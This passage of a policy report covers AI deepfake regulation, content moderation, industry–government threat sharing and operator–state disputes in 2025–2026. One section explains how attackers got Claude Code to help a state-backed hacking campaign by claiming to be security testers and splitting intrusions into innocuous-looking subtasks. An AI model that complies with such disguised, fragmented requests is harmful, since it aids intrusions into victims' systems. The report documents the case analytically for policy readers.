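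That is about 190 sexualised images a minute for 11 days. The figure for children is based on only about 100 sampled images, so even if the sample was perfectly random, the true number could plausibly be between 18,000 and 28,000. CCDH didn't assess whether the people shown had consented, and some users were editing pictures of themselves. "Sexualised" is also a broader category than "illegal".

Other counts support the general scale. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, citing the New York Times and CCDH. According to Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images it examined, and 81% of those images showed women.

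Regulators responded within days of the first reports:

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Asked X for an explanation |
| 9 January | X | Limited Grok's image tool on X to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporarily blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation |
| By 15 January | X | Said Grok would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing |
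| 26 January | European Commission | Opened a DSA investigation |

The subscriber limit reduced the flow of images but did not end it, according to The Record's *UK launches formal investigation into X over ‘nudification’ of children images*. X then extended its restrictions to paying users and blocked the feature where it was illegal. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the new measures but kept its investigation open. Apple and Google did not remove X or Grok from their stores, and three US senators objected in January.

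Despite the restrictions, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's own website in June, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which cites a Wired investigation. Guides to bypassing the restrictions were also circulating publicly. SpaceX, xAI's owner, told investors that legal risks connected with Grok could cost it more than €460 million.

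### Where the Grok inquiries stand

Neither the British nor the European inquiry had reached a decision by early December 2026. Ofcom's inquiry is limited to X, because the UK's Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users can encounter one another's content. Ofcom can't investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. So it can examine how X handled the pictures Grok posted, but not the making of the same pictures in a private chat.

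Ofcom found that some X accounts could view pornography without proof that the user was an adult, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October. After X fixed this, Ofcom stopped investigating X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had breached them. It is still investigating X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material. If the evidence supports a breach, Ofcom will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

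The Commission is examining whether X assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform. The DSA requires a very large platform to produce a special report before it introduces a feature that critically affects its risks. PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'* lists this among the duties in question.

X's published reports look weak on this point. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of the three annual reports mentions Grok as a risk, and one rates the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. That seems right for the Grok account, which posts on X at users' request, but less obvious for the separate Grok app. The Commission's decision could settle how far a platform may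 define its own service in these reports.

In July, the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the DSA, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), but the Grok investigation continued.

Criminal cases against users have moved faster. Techdirt notes that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse material, in some cases after X reported them to the US clearing house for such reports. X's records therefore helped to identify people who had used a model from its own corporate group. Victims are also suing xAI, and xAI has sued a user.

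### App stores and the apps that change after review

App stores can enforce a ban effectively when a government names the app. Hyperdimensional's *Who Governs the Internet?* gives the example of India, which removed TikTok from the app stores on most phones by ordering Apple and Google to stop offering it. Stores have much more difficulty finding every app whose developer is hiding a forbidden function.

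Apple and Google both ban nudify apps. But Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) cites research showing that such apps remained widely available and had generated more than $100 million in revenue. Developers commonly submit a harmless photo editor, then add the nudify tool in an update after Apple or Google has approved the app. If the AI model runs on the developer's own server, the developer may be able to add the tool without an update. The senators asked the companies how they identify repeat offenders and monitor apps after approval. The stores also earn commission on many in-app purchases, so a nudify app they miss harms them less than it harms the victims.

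Authorities have begun to press the stores directly. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). On the day the EU's ban took effect, the Commission asked both stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps from spreading (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). It asked Meta because of the company's role in advertising. The senators cite investigations that found large ad campaigns for these apps on Facebook and Instagram, even though Meta prohibits them.

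Stricter app store rules would not remove nudify websites. Nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were online in the EU on the first afternoon of the EU's ban, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. One afternoon is too short to judge the ban by, but the only site that seemed to have gone offline was subject to the law of Estonia, an EU member. Regulators will probably need help from search engines, hosting companies and payment companies to reach operators outside the EU.

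### How a payment company changed a model hub

Civitai, a popular hub for image models, shows how much a payment company can influence what a hub offers. Researchers at Oxford University reported in 2025 that nearly 35,000 models adapted to produce images of particular real people were available to download, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women. Making such a model took as few as 20 photos.

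The model hub Civitai lost its card processor in May 2025 because of its explicit content. Later that month, it banned all models made to depict real people. It cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, and said the payment companies it hoped to work with required the change. Users had been able to complain about these models for years, but losing card payments threatened Civitai's income immediately.

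The ban removed the models from the most convenient place to find them, but copies remained on people's computers. By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, a larger hub, according to the news site 404 Media. A hub can limit casual use by banning models, but determined users can still get a model as long as one copy survives.

Ofcom can also ask a British court to order payment companies to withdraw from a site that keeps breaking the law, or internet providers to block it. Griffiths (2026), who directs Ofcom's online safety work, explains why this is slow in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee. Ofcom can start the process only while a breach continues, so a site can avoid an order by blocking British visitors and then reopening later. He suggests allowing orders in advance and orders that automatically cover copies of a banned site.

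### Matching known images by fingerprint

Platforms can block copies of an image they already know about by comparing fingerprints, short codes calculated from a picture's appearance. One common method is PDQ, which Meta released for anyone to use. It shrinks the picture to a small greyscale grid, measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark, and records whether each is stronger or weaker than the median. The result is a string of 256 ones and zeros, which the platform compares with the strings on its list:

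| New upload | Positions that differ from the known image | Match at the usual limit of 31? |
|---|---|---|
| The same image, resized | Perhaps 8 | Yes |
| The same image, heavily cropped | Perhaps 70 | No |
| A new deepfake of the same person | About 128 | No |

The fingerprints of two unrelated pictures typically differ in about 128 of their 256 positions, because unrelated strings agree in about half of their positions by chance. A new deepfake is unrelated in this sense, even if it shows the same woman in the same room, because the overall pattern of light and dark has changed. Fingerprints therefore work well against reposts of the same picture but poorly against someone who can generate a hundred new ones.

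Victims can use fingerprints without showing anyone the image. StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, calculates the fingerprint on the victim's own device and sends only the fingerprint to participating platforms, which can use it to block the image before anyone posts it there. But the victim must have a copy of the image, and many people learn about a deepfake only after others have seen it.

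To catch images they haven't seen before, platforms need programs called classifiers, which have done badly outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, published in 2025, tested leading open-source detectors on deepfakes that were circulating online. On a standard measure of accuracy, the image detectors scored 45% lower than they had on older test sets, and the video detectors 50% lower. Commercial detectors did better but did not reach the accuracy of human forensic experts. Even a perfect detector could establish only that AI had made a nude image, not whether the person shown had agreed to it.

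In the United States, making platforms search for illegal images may endanger prosecutions. Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025) makes this argument about an FTC settlement with a large pornography company over child abuse material. American courts have generally accepted evidence from platforms' scans because the companies chose to scan. If a government agency orders the scanning, a defendant can argue that the company searched private files on the state's behalf without a warrant, and a court might exclude the evidence. The Take It Down Act reduces this danger because its process starts with a victim's request rather than a general search.

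### Labels that disappear on the way

A provenance label records where an image came from. Under Content Credentials, the main industry standard, a camera or an AI service attaches signed information to the file, so a platform can check that nobody has altered it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Faisal notes that providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

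Labels survive only if every platform preserves them. Many platforms compress uploads and discard the attached information, and screenshots don't include it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it placed the notice in the description, where few people would look. The same month, the publication Indicator reported on a larger test in which Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube correctly labelled about 30% of 516 AI-generated posts.

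China's rules address this weakness by requiring platforms to read the hidden label and forbidding people to remove it maliciously. This should help with output from services that comply, but it can't help when someone runs an open model at home that never adds a label. Many models from Civitai work this way, so a missing label is poor evidence that a photo is real.

### Whether platforms remove too much

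Critics of removal laws fear that platforms will delete lawful content to avoid penalties, and the Take It Down Act gives critics reason for that fear. It protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, and doesn't require the platform to hear from the person who posted it. A platform that takes longer than 48 hours to remove an image after a request risks a penalty. False requests are also a real risk. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

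Platforms make many mistakes. Meta estimated in January 2025 that one or two of every ten removals the previous month might have been wrong. It then relaxed several rules and reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half in early 2025. These figures cover everything Meta removes, so they aren't an error rate for intimate images, which are easier to recognise than hate speech or misinformation.

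Payment companies can cause even broader removals. In July 2025 the games store itch.io hid all its adult games from search and browsing after payment companies raised concerns, although many of the games were lawful and didn't involve real people. Laws against nudification tools can also cover too much. xAI has sued to block Minnesota's ban, which Techdirt, though scathing about xAI's chatbot Grok, considers far too broad and probably unconstitutional.

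For intimate images, however, the measured failures are mostly failures to remove content. X left up every image that the Michigan researchers reported as nonconsensual nudity, Grok's website still hosted deepfakes five months after xAI restricted the tool, and nudify apps earned millions in stores that prohibit them. These findings do not cover how platforms have behaved since the 48-hour rule took effect, when the incentive to delete became much stronger.

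Platforms can also correct a wrongful removal more easily than a failure to remove. A platform can restore a picture the next day, with some harm to the person who posted it, but it can't recall a deepfake that thousands of people have saved. This is a good reason to remove intimate images quickly and review doubtful cases afterwards. The DSA gives users in the EU a right to appeal, while the Take It Down Act lets the platform decide whether to review a removal.

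## How companies and public bodies share information and act together

Infrastructure operators often notice an attack before any government does, but they can't arrest anyone, and each sees only what happens on its own systems. Public bodies have legal powers and sometimes secret intelligence, but they seldom hold the customer records. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 combine the two in different ways:

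| Case | Who saw the threat first | What they passed on | Who had legal power | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat sharing: hacking with Claude | Anthropic | Warnings to victims, authorities and other companies | Police and other authorities; Anthropic could close accounts | Nothing that Anthropic has made public |
| Takedown: the Lumma malware | Microsoft and other security companies | Lists of domains and data on infections | US courts, and police in several countries | Control of more than 1,300 domains |
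| Restricted release: Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Access to the model, and reports of flaws | Each software maker, over its own code | Patches, and members' experience with the model |
| Joint warning: copying of US models | AI companies | Reports of suspected copying | The companies, over accounts; the warning bound nobody | A government promise to share intelligence |

### A hacking campaign that used Claude

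In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

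The attackers got Claude to help by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work. In one typical sequence, Claude searched for a weakness and prepared an attack over one to four hours. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

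Anthropic investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it found them. It told the authorities, "industry partners" and some of the affected organisations, then published a report in November. The report doesn't name the authorities or partners, and it contains no IP addresses, domain names or file fingerprints that other companies could search for in their own records. Anthropic may have shared such details privately, but companies that had only the report could learn how the hackers worked and had no means of checking whether the hackers had been in their networks.

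Anthropic could see only what the hackers did with Claude. If the hackers also used another developer's model or rented servers from a cloud company, only those companies could have known. This is the main argument for companies sharing information with each other as well as with governments.

### The bodies and laws behind routine sharing

Most sharing goes through standing bodies. Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) collect warnings from companies in one industry and pass them to other companies in that industry. The United States has them for banks, hospitals, water utilities and many other sectors. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, set up in 2021, in which officials and companies plan for and respond to attacks.

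A company's lawyers may still advise against sharing, since a customer could sue over disclosed data or a regulator could use an admission against the company. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack, software flaws or defensive methods in the way the act sets out. It also exempts the information from public records requests and limits regulators' use of it. Sharing under the act is voluntary, but companies that share must first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

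The act lets competitors exchange threat information without breaking antitrust law, but it doesn't permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. Two cloud providers could warn each other about an attacker's IP addresses, but they couldn't rely on the act to compare customer lists to find a developer that had split a training run between them. The act also excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service, so its protection is doubtful when an AI company warns a rival about customers copying its model.

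Congress let the act lapse in October 2025, revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Sharing after that date is protected only if Congress has renewed the act again, so a cautious company has to check whether it is in force before sending a warning.

There is little evidence that the system works. The act led to a free government service that automatically passes signs of attacks from one computer to another. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of signs shared through the service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one major contributor stopped sharing them. The number of signs shared is also a poor measure of success, since one timely warning can be more useful than many old IP addresses.

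The EU relies more on compulsory reporting. Under the NIS2 directive, companies in important sectors must send an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The directive also requires member states to let companies share information with each other voluntarily. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting within 24 hours. The duty doesn't cover flaws that good-faith researchers have found and nobody has exploited.

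In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, collects and distributes warnings. Companies can second staff to it part-time. The UK has no close equivalent of the American protection from lawsuits. A government bill introduced in November 2025 would set reporting deadlines like the EU's and extend them to data centres.

### Taking down Lumma

Lumma is a program that steals passwords, bank details and cryptocurrency from Windows computers. Its Russian developer rented it to other criminals for $250 or more. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) reports more than 394,000 infected computers between 16 March and 16 May 2025.

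Microsoft could see the infections but had no power over the domain names through which Lumma received stolen data. On 13 May it filed a civil suit in a federal court in Georgia. The court's temporary order required the companies controlling the domains to hand them to Microsoft, as the law firm Faegre Drinker's *The Lumma Seizure* (2025) explains. A registrar can suspend an abusive name under its contract with ICANN, but a single court order could cover about 2,300 names at once and let Microsoft take over many of them.

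Microsoft planned to redirect more than 1,300 of the domains to its own servers, a technique called sinkholing. It works as follows:

1. An infected computer looks up the domain to deliver stolen data.
2. The domain name system now returns the address of a Microsoft server.
3. The computer contacts that server, so the criminals receive nothing from it through that domain.
4. Microsoft records the computer's IP address, which can help an internet provider or the police find the victim.

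Police in Europe and Japan helped with the parts of Lumma's network in their countries, and law enforcement handled about 300 of the redirected domains. The US Justice Department acted separately under criminal law, using two warrants to seize five domains where Lumma's customers logged in. It seized two on 19 May. The next day Lumma's operators told customers about three replacements, and the department seized those a day later.

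Lumma recovered quickly. Its network began growing again within weeks, according to Trend Micro's *Back to Business* (2025). Among Trend Micro's customers, the number of accounts Lumma targeted dipped slightly in May and returned to its usual level between June and July. Lumma's developer said the authorities had wiped his server but couldn't confiscate it because of its location. His group then relied less on Cloudflare and more on Russian data centres, which it may have expected to respond more slowly to the police.

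Lumma seems to have suffered more when somebody published the identities of its alleged core members later in 2025. Trend Micro (2025) then saw a marked decline as customers moved to rival programs. Activity picked up again from the week of 20 October. By early 2026 Lumma was "back at scale", according to Bitdefender's *LummaStealer Is Getting a Second Life Alongside CastleLoader*. Meanwhile a competitor called Vidar had filled some of the gap (Recorded Future, *2025 Year in Review*, 2026). Even a lasting drop in Lumma infections therefore wouldn't have meant an equal drop in theft.

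Microsoft said it aimed to slow the criminals and cut their income, not to eliminate them. By that standard the operation had some success, and the redirected domains could help victims whether or not Lumma came back. But in its announcement, Microsoft did not say how many owners of infected computers had been warned.

Takedowns may last longer when arrests follow. Microsoft later worked with Health-ISAC, the hospitals' information-sharing centre, to seize 338 domains belonging to the phishing service RaccoonO365. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* reports that investigators' work with partners abroad led to arrests in Nigeria in December 2025. Lumma's developer, who was in Russia, was much harder to reach.

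These court orders can harm bystanders because judges usually hear only one side at first. In 2014 a judge let Microsoft take over domains belonging to No-IP, a legitimate service that some criminals had misused, without telling No-IP beforehand. No-IP said the takeover affected millions of innocent users, according to Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling* (2014). No-IP had an abuse team that could have dealt with the criminals' domain names individually. Lumma was an easier case because Microsoft targeted domains it believed the criminals controlled.

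### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations first so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

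Anthropic chose the members. It reported "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's abilities, but didn't say when these began or whether officials had any influence over the list. The US government's role was more visible in June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of work beforehand with the government, existing members and others. The new members included power, water and healthcare organisations, which the first group had largely lacked.

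This was a sensible way to protect many people quickly, since a flaw in Windows or Linux affects far more users than one in a small company's product. It also gave some of the world's richest companies, including Anthropic's suppliers Amazon and Google, early knowledge that their smaller competitors lacked. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that companies and governments outside the programme soon pressed for access. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, so entry depends less on an invitation. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, though it has suggested that an independent body might eventually run this kind of work.

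Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws that they or the model rated as serious. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The update gave no total for how many of the flaws the partners found had been fixed, though Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of Firefox.

There are better figures for open-source software, which Anthropic searched itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of flaws found by its models, which stood as follows on 2 November:

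| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they checked, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without that check, so the share of false alarms among those reports could be higher.

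In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck reports that Anthropic's records were inconsistent. About five months into the project, one list showed 202 fixed flaws while the dashboard showed 421. Claude had also rated 91.5% of flaws as serious or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. VulnCheck sells its own data on software flaws, but anyone can check these comparisons against Anthropic's published lists.

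In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. Anthropic has good reason to hide a flaw until a patch exists. In the meantime, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later confirm that it hasn't altered the details. But until the details are released, outsiders can't tell from the fingerprint whether the flaw is serious.

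### How much the model added

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from writing code to exploit it. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. The UK's AISI had also run its own tests and called the model a step up from earlier ones.

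It is less certain how much better Mythos Preview is than older models at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were also spending much more on finding flaws, so older models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. Epoch AI points to curl, a widely used program whose maintainers had already checked it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five problems in curl, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor.

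Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at picking out the flaws that matter. This is still useful because people's time was the project's scarcest resource.

### What the rush to patch cost

Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't design patches fast enough. The dashboard showed 421 patches around the start of September and 629 two months later, an increase of about 100 a month. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take nearly four years. It should take less time than that, since Anthropic's count misses some patches and maintainers may reasonably ignore minor flaws, but AI will also keep finding new ones.

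Maintainers also had little time to fix flaws. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Less than three weeks before the launch, maintainers had still patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. The two-month head start helped companies with large security teams much more than it helped volunteers.

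Patches can also break the systems they are meant to protect. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports former security officials' warnings that pressure to fix flaws quickly raises the risk of downtime. Old systems are especially fragile, and in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle to upgrade them as AI keeps finding flaws.

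The outages of November 2026 made this a public issue. Within about a week, failures hit Microsoft's email and office services, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US air traffic system and the National Security Agency (NSA). *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government saw no sign that the outages were linked or that an attack had occurred. The director of national intelligence said the NSA's outage resulted from work to patch flaws that AI had found, while Microsoft denied that AI caused its failure.

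A broader claim, that such patching caused the outages, rests on weaker evidence. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) relays a report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress this. None of this evidence traces a particular failure to a flaw found through Glasswing, and other companies' models were finding flaws too. Delaying the patches would also have been risky, because attackers could have found the same flaws. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, defended the upgrades and told Americans to expect more outages, according to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026).

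### A joint warning about copied models

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They allegedly used distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. According to the news site CyberScoop, the agencies allege that the companies sent millions of requests through different accounts and platforms to avoid notice. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the agencies date the activity to late 2024 or earlier.

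The NSA, FBI and CISA object to the scale and concealment of the distillation campaigns and to the use of American models without permission, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They accept that distillation itself is a legitimate research technique.

American companies had already made much the same accusation. Just Security recounts that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. Early in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported copying by Chinese firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The agencies later listed all three. OpenAI and Anthropic also told a House committee what they had detected, according to the security association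 ASIS.

The agencies may have had their own intelligence, but the AI companies hold the records of who asked a model what, and from which account. Outsiders can't inspect those records to judge how much copying took place. The companies also have a commercial interest in the accusation, because a government that believes their Chinese competitors are stealing is more likely to restrict those competitors. The accusation may well be true, and several companies reported similar activity, but they all had the same reason to publicise it.

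The warning had no legal force. AI companies could already close suspicious accounts, and other parts of the government would have to impose any sanctions. In April the White House had promised to give the companies intelligence about copying and to help develop defences, according to *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). A company that can see only its own accounts could use that intelligence to recognise one customer operating under many names.

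The standing bodies also passed on the September warning. WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026) reached American water utilities two days later, although few of them have an AI model worth copying. Sharing centres pass on many warnings like this, and a small utility's staff have to find the ones that concern them.

China's embassy in Washington had already called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Chinese officials reportedly gave a more specific answer in July talks with American officials, defending distillation as a standard technique. That answer disputes that distillation is wrong, rather than that it takes place.

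People close to the subject disagree about how much copying matters. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. To test the official's view, the government would need evidence of how the Chinese companies trained their models, as well as the American companies' account records.

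## When operators and governments pressure or refuse each other

Operators and governments that cooperate against hackers can also use their powers on each other. Most of these conflicts begin when one side wants to use a system, or to stop someone else from using it, and the other side refuses.

| Side | Means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Withdraw service | Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, 2025 |
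| Operator | Limit service by area or purpose | Starlink near Crimea, 2022 |
| Operator | Write terms of use | Anthropic's ban on two military uses of Claude |
| State | License | US licences for exporting AI chips |
| State | Buy | The Pentagon's contracts for Starlink |
| State | Designate | The Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" |
| State | Sanction | US sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor |
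| State | Block | Indonesia's and Malaysia's blocks on Grok |
| State | Threaten | China's questioning of Nvidia about suspected back doors |

An operator can also turn down a government's request, as ICANN and RIPE NCC did when Ukraine asked them to disconnect Russia. Operators can refuse most easily when they don't need the government's money or permission. Withdrawing service hurts most when the customer has no good alternative.

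### Starlink over Crimea

In autumn 2022 Ukrainian forces preparing to attack Russian positions in Crimea found that they had no Starlink connection there. People still disagree about why:

- **Service cut.** Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk said that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast.
- **Service never switched on.** Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there. He said he had refused an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol because SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. He later added that US sanctions barred service in Crimea without the government's approval. Isaacson accepted the correction.
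- **A different cut.** Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown during Ukraine's counteroffensive that September, which included part of the Kherson region. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Schramm considers it secondary whether Musk switched coverage off or didn't switch it on, because Musk made the decision alone either way. The distinction doesn't change how much power he had, but it matters to an army. Commanders can plan around an area that has never had coverage, whereas a sudden cut can strand troops mid-operation.

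Governments have since gained some of this power through contracts. The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine. Isaacson said SpaceX had also given the US military control of some equipment and services, so Musk no longer set their geographic limits. In September 2023, US Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said the military would need assurances that commercial systems would stay available in wartime.

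These changes help Ukraine only while Washington supports it. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's Starlink access during talks about the country's minerals. Musk denied the report. A year later Ukraine and SpaceX introduced a list of approved terminals to stop Russian forces from using the service. SpaceX can evidently restrict access terminal by terminal when it and the Ukrainian government agree on whom to exclude.

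### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Much of the material was in the Netherlands. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate because its terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

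Microsoft relied on its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, and said it had not looked at the Israeli defence ministry's content. The records supported parts of the reporting. They showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services, but they couldn't show whose calls were in the files.

Microsoft had said in May that an earlier review found no evidence that its technology was used to harm people in Gaza. It had also said that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. The journalists had sources who knew what the unit was storing, and Microsoft acted only after they published. A cloud company can therefore restrict what customers use its services for but have little ability to enforce the restriction unless someone inside the customer's organisation talks.

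According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, before Microsoft had made its decision, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft continued to provide other services to Israel, including cybersecurity. The withdrawal enforced Microsoft's terms, but it probably inconvenienced the unit more than it limited its ability to spy.

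A government can also prevent such a refusal in advance. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that Israel's cloud contract with Google and Amazon forbids them from suspending service even if Israel breaks their terms of use.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic had less control over its military customer than SpaceX or Microsoft had over theirs. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic couldn't read the military's requests, or alter or shut down a model after delivery, so it could only set terms in a contract.

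Those terms allowed work including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law predated what AI made possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to wage lethal warfare on its own. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

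On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile because together they treated Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. He formally designated the company on 3 March. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying the decision, emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close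 here."

### Continued use

The military kept using Claude for months after calling it a risk. Claude helped sort and analyse intelligence in Maven, a system run by the software company Palantir, according to a BBC report relayed by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The Pentagon had planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August, but Claude was in so many systems that the removal took longer. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

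Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir has an interest in showing that Maven doesn't depend on one model. But if Sankar is right, Claude was easier to replace than the long phase-out suggests, and the Pentagon could have protected itself by changing suppliers.

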